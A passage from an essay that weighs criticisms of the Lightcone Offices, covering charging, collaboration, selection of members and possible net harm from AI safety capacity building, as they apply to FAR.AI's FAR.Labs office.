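Some of the practical doubts apply less to FAR.Labs. FAR.AI employs people specifically to run the space, whereas Lightcone's leaders were trying to run their offices alongside other work. FAR.Labs also charges for long stays. Habryka later argued that charging was one of the main improvements at Lighthaven, because people behave less strangely toward a host who isn't giving them things for free. FAR.Labs's subsidy weakens this effect, but a team that gets nothing from the office still has a reason to leave.

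Pace's complaint about collaboration could apply fully to FAR.Labs. FAR.AI says the office encourages partnerships, but it has not named a project started there by people who didn't already know each other. One or two good examples would do much to answer the complaint.

The concern about who gets in is harder to assess because FAR.AI does not publish how it chooses among qualified applicants. FAR.Labs ties membership to a person's work, which is a better test than standing in a social movement, but its first residents included people from the Lightcone Offices. An inner circle could form at FAR.Labs just as easily, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

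The doubt about net harm applies however well FAR.Labs is run. The office exists to help AI safety work grow, and its funder classed the second grant as "capacity building". FAR.AI itself tests models for the companies that build them. Someone who accepts Habryka's argument could reasonably object to all of this.

The best reply is that the argument is about particular kinds of work, and an office can choose whom it supports. Habryka did not think all AI safety work was harmful, and wanted the community to try to delay AI development. In 2025 FAR.Labs hosted a seminar that serves that aim, on a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. Research that exposes flaws in AI systems might also serve it, if the findings make companies and governments more cautious. Most members were presumably working on AI safety before they arrived, so the office may do more to help them work well than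 to increase the number of people in the field.

Lightcone's later choices support this reply. At Lighthaven it kept a much smaller, more carefully chosen group of permanent residents, and Habryka felt good about supporting all of them. The team never concluded that places to meet in person were unimportant.

FAR.AI could defend FAR.Labs in the same way, but the defense depends on who the members are and what they work on, and outsiders have to take most of that on trust.
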